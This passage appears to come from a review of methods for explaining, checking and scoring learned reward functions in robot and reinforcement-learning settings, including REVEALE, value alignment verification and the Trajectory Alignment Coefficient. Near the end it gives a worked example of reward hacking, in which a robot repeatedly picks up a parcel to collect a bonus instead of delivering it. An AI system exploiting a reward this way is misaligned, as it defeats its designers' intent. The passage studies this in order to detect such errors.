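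Naming the feature raised the score by 0.021 on average. The score fell by 0.018 when participants had no guidance and by 0.016 when they watched the robot's movement. Naming the feature was significantly better than each of the other conditions (p < 0.001), though the differences were only about 4% of the score's range. Watching the robot was not significantly better than having no guidance (p = 0.966).

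However, the three conditions differed in more than the explanation. After naming a feature, the robot assumed that the new demonstrations were mainly about that feature and gave that feature extra weight in learning. In the other two conditions it treated all features alike, because it couldn't know what the person was attending to. When Merker and colleagues removed the extra weight, the average change after a named feature was −0.017, practically the same as in the other conditions. When they applied the extra weight in every condition, naming a feature still gave better results, but the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183).

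The study therefore gives little evidence that hearing a feature's name improves people's demonstrations themselves, but it does support combining two steps: telling people what to concentrate on and then interpreting their demonstrations accordingly. This is a benefit of feature-based requests, because a robot that has asked about the laptop, unlike one that has only shown a movement, has a reason to treat the answer as being about the laptop. Participants who had watched the movement often misidentified the feature it handled badly, while those who had heard the feature's name overwhelmingly reported concentrating on it.

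With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in the demonstrations themselves. The robot also always named the right feature, because the experimenters had chosen the fault. In practice, it would sometimes name the wrong one, and the extra weight would then make it update strongly on demonstrations of a feature that needed no correction.

Neither explanation significantly reduced the workload of teaching, which averaged 25.6 with a named feature, 28.3 after watching the robot and 28.1 without guidance (p = 0.48). Merker and colleagues point out that participants had to push the same arm along the same kind of path every time. They suspect that explanations would instead reduce the number of demonstrations people need to give, which the experiment fixed at three. The result doesn't contradict the higher workload that Sanneman and Shah found for full reward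 information, since one feature name is far less to take in than a whole list.

Five participants preferred to hear the feature, five preferred to see the movement, and two preferred no guidance. Those who liked the movement said it gave them something concrete to repair, and one found it easiest to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". Those who liked the named feature said it let them concentrate on one thing. These reasons are compatible, so a robot could show its movement and name the feature it was unsure about, though Merker and colleagues did not test that combination.

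The experiment also compared very short versions of the two families. In one condition, the robot named a feature without stating its current weight. In the other, it showed a single movement that nobody had chosen for how much it would reveal. An algorithm like the one Huang and colleagues used to teach people a car's driving style might have found a more informative movement. Stating the feature's current weight, as in "I keep 10 centimetres from the laptop because I give that distance little importance", might also have worked better.

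### Linear rewards with readable features

Merker and colleagues' robot used a linear reward with features that had names like "distance to the laptop". The framework behind Sanneman and Shah's comparisons also used a linear reward. Such a reward is the easiest case for a feature-based explanation because someone has already identified the features, their names describe them accurately, and each weight applies in every situation. The good results for direct information depend on these conditions.

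A feature-based explanation of a neural reward model would first require extracting the features, which might produce a long list with unreliable names. The 2022 results give some reason to expect that grouping the features would help, but only if the groups were accurate and the names reliable. Demonstrations don't require groups or names, but the viewer has to guess what the model responds to from a very large number of possibilities.

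Researchers could compare the two families using a reward model with known features that they built in themselves. One group would receive the correct features and weights, another would receive the features that an automatic method had recovered, and a third would see scored examples. All three would then predict which of two new answers the model prefers. The gap between the first two groups would show how much errors in the recovered features reduce people's understanding, and the third group's results would show whether examples work better even though they don't name the features.

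## Using explanations to detect a wrong reward

Checking a reward is easier than learning it from scratch. A person who wants the delivery robot to go round the mud on map A and through it on map B doesn't need to know the exact penalties, only whether they lead to those choices. But to check the reward, the person must know what they want and be able to express it in the same form as the explanation, either as weights or as behaviour.

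### Correcting a reward through its features

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, use feature-based explanations to find and repair errors in a learned reward. In their main example, a car learns from recordings in which the driver always stops for a pedestrian walking two dogs. Dogs seldom cross the road alone, so the recordings may not include such a case. Four different rewards then fit the recorded scene equally well:

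| The car earns reward for stopping for | Pedestrian with dogs | Pedestrian alone | Dog alone | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Stops | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |
| Pedestrians with dogs | Stops | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
| Pedestrians or dogs | Stops | Stops | Stops | Drives on |
| Any object | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |

The third reward is the intended one, but suppose the car has learned the second. Someone who watched it in the recorded scene would see nothing wrong. Mahmud and colleagues' method, REVEALE, looks for the error like this:

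1. From pairs of runs in which one is ranked above the other, the system estimates how probable each reward is and adopts the most probable one.
2. The tester picks a situation from the training data, such as the dogs with their owner. The system shows the reward there and a number for each feature's influence on it.
3. The tester accepts or rejects this explanation. A low number for "dog" is a reason to reject it, because the car should stop for dogs whoever is with them.
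4. After a rejection, the tester either supplies the right numbers or looks at the explanation of another plausible reward and says which of the two is closer to the intention.
5. The system discards every reward whose explanation conflicts with this feedback and adopts the most probable of the rest. The process repeats until the tester accepts all the explanations.

The tester can see the error in a familiar scene without having to think of a stray dog. This is possible because the system can measure a feature's influence by its gradient, which is how fast the reward changes as the feature increases, even if the feature never varied in training. One of the test domains had no lava in its training maps, so a learned reward could give lava any weight without making a mistake on those maps. The gradient shows this weight even on a map without lava.

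The gradient of a linear reward is its list of weights, which is the same in every situation. Mahmud and colleagues prove that one perfect explanation from the tester therefore removes all ambiguity about the reward. This result has little practical use, because the tester would have to write down the intended weights, and someone who could do that would hardly need a learned reward.

Comparing two explanations is more realistic. On average, each comparison of randomly generated explanations halves the volume of possible weights, so k comparisons remove a share of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is 99% after seven comparisons. This narrows each weight less when there are many features. With ten weights, the remaining 1% could still allow each weight to vary over 63% of its original range, because 0.63¹⁰ is about 0.01. Mahmud and colleagues note that real explanations may not be random in the way the proof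 requires.

The explanations tested include saliency maps, which here give the size of each gradient without its sign. Even a perfect saliency map therefore leaves up to 2ᵈ possible rewards for d features. For the delivery robot, there would be eight possible rewards, half of which would reward it for entering mud.

The table shows the average reward that agents earned in new environments when the feedback consisted of comparisons. "No explanations" means learning from ranked runs alone.

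| Domain | Gap in the training data | No explanations | Gradients | Saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | Water always in the same places | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | Dogs always with people | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | No lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | Roads with good phone reception tended to have more accidents | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
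| CoinRush | Coins and enemies always the same colours | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

The experiments used 64 comparisons of explanations in each of the first three domains, which have linear rewards, and 256 in each of the other two, which have non-linear rewards. Gradients brought the agents close to the best possible reward in every domain except AVNav. Ranking more trajectories would not have done the same, because the extra trajectories had the same gaps and accuracy stopped improving at 128 trajectories for linear rewards and 1,024 for non-linear ones.

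In DogWalk, saliency maps led to much worse behaviour than no explanations, probably because they indicated that dogs mattered but not whether the car should stop for them. Mahmud and colleagues' conclusion that every type of explanation improves on the older methods therefore doesn't hold for this measure. A high average reward also doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, since with gradients the DogWalk car's average was almost perfect but it still ran into people or dogs about 11% of the time.

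All this feedback was simulated, and the paper reports no human participants. Its method assumes that the tester's answers are accurate, but a real tester would have to judge dozens of pairs of lists, each giving numbers for features such as "dog", "human" and "human with dog", and would sometimes choose wrongly. Because the system discards every reward that conflicts with the feedback, one wrong answer about a linear reward could eliminate the intended reward. *Tell me why* (2024) points out that the method also works only where people can understand the features. And if the car had no feature for dogs, every candidate reward would be wrong. The tester could keep rejecting explanations, which would at least show that something was missing, but comparing explanations could not supply the missing feature.

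### A short test of alignment

Brown and colleagues compare their approach, value alignment verification, to a driving test. The tester prepares a short set of questions once and can then give it to any robot. A robot passes only if its answers show that its best behaviour is also best under the tester's reward.

An algorithm builds the test from the inequalities that the best choices place on the weights, made strict to exclude ties, and deletes those that follow from others. For maps A and B, with m and c again the penalties for mud and steps, two remain:

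2m − 3c > 0 and 4c − m > 0

A robot with penalties of 5 and 1 gets 7 and −1, so it fails on map B. A robot with penalties of 1.8 and 1 gets 0.6 and 2.2, so it passes. It takes the right route on both maps even though its mud penalty is 1.8 instead of the intended 3. This result applies only to those maps. On the earlier map, where the detour adds two steps, this robot would take a different route from one with the intended penalty.

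The questions depend on what the tester can find out about the robot. In the table, k is the number of features and n is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to.

| What the tester asks for | Questions needed | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 | Alignment |
| The reward in chosen states | At most k | Alignment |
| The values of states and actions | At most k(n + 1) | Alignment |
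| Preferences between trajectories | Few; the number grows logarithmically with the accuracy required | Alignment, if the answers imply all the inequalities |
| Actions | No finite number is enough | Nothing for certain |

Rewards from k suitable states give k equations, which the tester can solve for the weights. With Q-values, subtracting the expected discounted value of the next state from an action's Q-value gives the reward for the current state, and the tester can then solve for the weights in the same way. These guarantees assume that the robot acts optimally under its own reward and that this reward is linear in features the robot and the tester share.

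A tester can't certify a robot from its actions because the robot may choose at random. If one of four moves is right in each state, a robot that picks at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing a test of five questions. More questions make this less likely but never impossible. A robot that always makes the same choice in a given state is easier to check because one question per state is enough, but a tester can cover every state only in a small world.

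In one example from Brown and colleagues, a robot on an island earns 50 at the goal and loses 1 on ordinary ground and 50 in water. Two comparisons are enough to verify any robot that meets the assumptions. One checks that it prefers reaching the goal to wandering over ordinary ground, and the other that it prefers ordinary ground to water. A test that asked for the robot's move in every critical state, where a wrong move greatly reduces the reward, tested the same thing many times.

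The researchers also generated 50 misaligned robots for grids of various sizes. Tests based on weights or preferences caught all of them. Among the tests based on actions, the one that used SCOT to choose informative runs caught nearly all of them. A shorter test, with questions taken from the inequalities, missed more.

Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that preference questions can be too strict when both trajectories are poor, because a robot may rank them wrongly but never choose either. The tester would then reject a robot that behaves perfectly.

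Most people can't write their reward down, so for them the system repeatedly asks which of two trajectories they prefer, then builds the test from their answers. In a driving simulation with computer-generated preferences, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 original questions. When the researchers gave their own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72%, on a set of rewards chosen so that guessing would give about 50%. Some of the errors may come from how the researchers labeled the rewards. They counted a reward as aligned if the best drive under it looked reasonable, and they acknowledge that this overlooks situations the drive did not reach.

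### Scoring a reward by its ranking of runs

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a reward's ranking of runs with a person's. A designer can use it to check whether a change has brought the reward closer to the intention, which a pass or a fail doesn't show. In an example from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a car earns 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. This ranking seems right. But a driving style that crashes one time in ten has an average reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, and most people wouldn't. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs among these four options and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Few people would guess from the original three numbers that the crash penalty must be above 90 to correct the ranking.

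The same paper reports an experiment with 11 people who had studied or used reinforcement learning. They chose the better of two reward functions for an agent in a small grid with food and water. The agent should go hungry as little as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty. Participants could look at an expert's ranking of 12 runs, with videos, and each worked with three levels of help.

| Help | Better reward chosen | Workload, 1 to 7 |
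|---|---|---|
| The reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| The same, with coefficients | 93% | 1.96 |
| The same, with coefficients and a chart comparing the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Both kinds of added help improved choices and reduced workload significantly. The first row is the most relevant to feature-based explanations. The participants in that row had the complete reward functions, a simple world and relevant training, yet 55% of them did no better than chance. One wrote that it was hard to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

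The experiment's design partly explains the coefficient's benefit. The expert's ranking came from a formula, the number of time steps without hunger, and the experimenters used the same measure to decide which reward was better. A participant could do well by picking the reward with the higher coefficient without understanding either reward. The experiment therefore supports the coefficient as a tool for choosing rewards but not as a way of explaining them. Two participants liked the coefficient without the chart least, because it combined too much into one number. The chart showed which runs the reward had put in the wrong order.

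Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, set a harder task and used human judgements. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of attempts at the game *Lunar Lander* and picked the better attempt in each. Eleven practitioners then adjusted the eight weights of the reward function to match these choices. All 11 could see the total reward of each attempt, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time if the participant had seen the coefficient and 20% if not (p = 0.042).

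The result is fragile because the groups had only six and five participants. The 20% has a standard error of 20 percentage points, as it would if one participant's reward always worked and the other four never did. The work also remained slow, averaging 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without. The game's own reward function uses the same eight features and led to a landing on the pad every time, so the participants' difficulty was in choosing the weights. The coefficient doesn't indicate which weight is wrong, and Muslimani and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

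A ranking can also reveal errors only if they affect the runs in it. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* with a grid task in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They added a bonus for visiting an irrelevant square and compared the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient with their own Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient.

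| Reward | Trajectory coefficient | Policy coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| With a small bonus for the wrong square | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| With a large bonus for the wrong square | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| The same everywhere | −1.00 | −0.94 |

The method starts with pairs of good and poor runs. It trains a policy to imitate the poor runs, uses the good runs to estimate how an expert would value each action, and then improves the policy in small steps using these estimates. Each policy in the resulting series should be better than the last. The coefficient measures how closely the reward's ranking of the policies matches this order.

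The comparison put the older coefficient at a disadvantage because all the runs came from just two policies, one good and one mediocre. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* recommends using runs with clearly different kinds of behaviour. The newer coefficient also has limits. Its ordering of policies depends on estimates that may be poor when there are few runs, and Wang and colleagues warn that a high score supports the reward only in situations the runs cover.

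### Which errors show in weights and which in behaviour

Suppose the delivery robot's designer intends the usual reward with a penalty of 50 for collisions, and makes one of four mistakes.

| Mistake | In the list of weights | In the robot's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for collisions | A line is missing | Visible only where there are crowds, as on map C |
| A mud penalty of 1.2 instead of 3 | Visible to a reader who knows the right figure | The robot crosses the mud on map A |
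| A penalty for brown squares instead of muddy ones | The wrong feature is listed | Invisible until the robot meets dry brown ground |
| An extra +3 for each parcel picked up | Every line looks sensible | The robot keeps putting the parcel down and picking it up |

The last mistake comes from how the reward interacts with the environment. If putting the parcel down and picking it up each take one step, the robot gains 3 − 2 = 1 point every time it does both and never has a reason to deliver. The designer may have wanted that bonus but not foreseen that the robot could collect it repeatedly. A ranking of ordinary deliveries would not reveal the problem either, because none of them includes repeated pickups. The designer has to train an agent on the reward and watch what it does, or add runs from such agents to the ranking.

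The missing penalty and the wrong feature are the opposite case. A reader can spot them in a short list within seconds, while a viewer could watch hundreds of normal deliveries without noticing either. This is also why REVEALE could find errors in scenes where the car behaved correctly.

A wrong weight is harder to classify. The list shows it, but a designer may know that mud should be worse than a step without knowing whether the right figure is 1.2 or 3. The practitioners who chose between complete reward functions had much the same difficulty. The robot's choice on map A is easier to judge, since the designer only has to know which route it should take. None of these studies gave people rewards with known faults of each kind and counted how many they found with each explanation, so this division is based on the examples and on how the methods work.

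It is also hard to tell from behaviour what needs correcting, since a robot that drives through the mud on map A may have the wrong weights or just poor training. The designer can separate these causes by reading the weights and working out the best route under those weights. If that route goes round the mud, the reward did not cause the robot's choice, and raising the mud penalty would add a second error.
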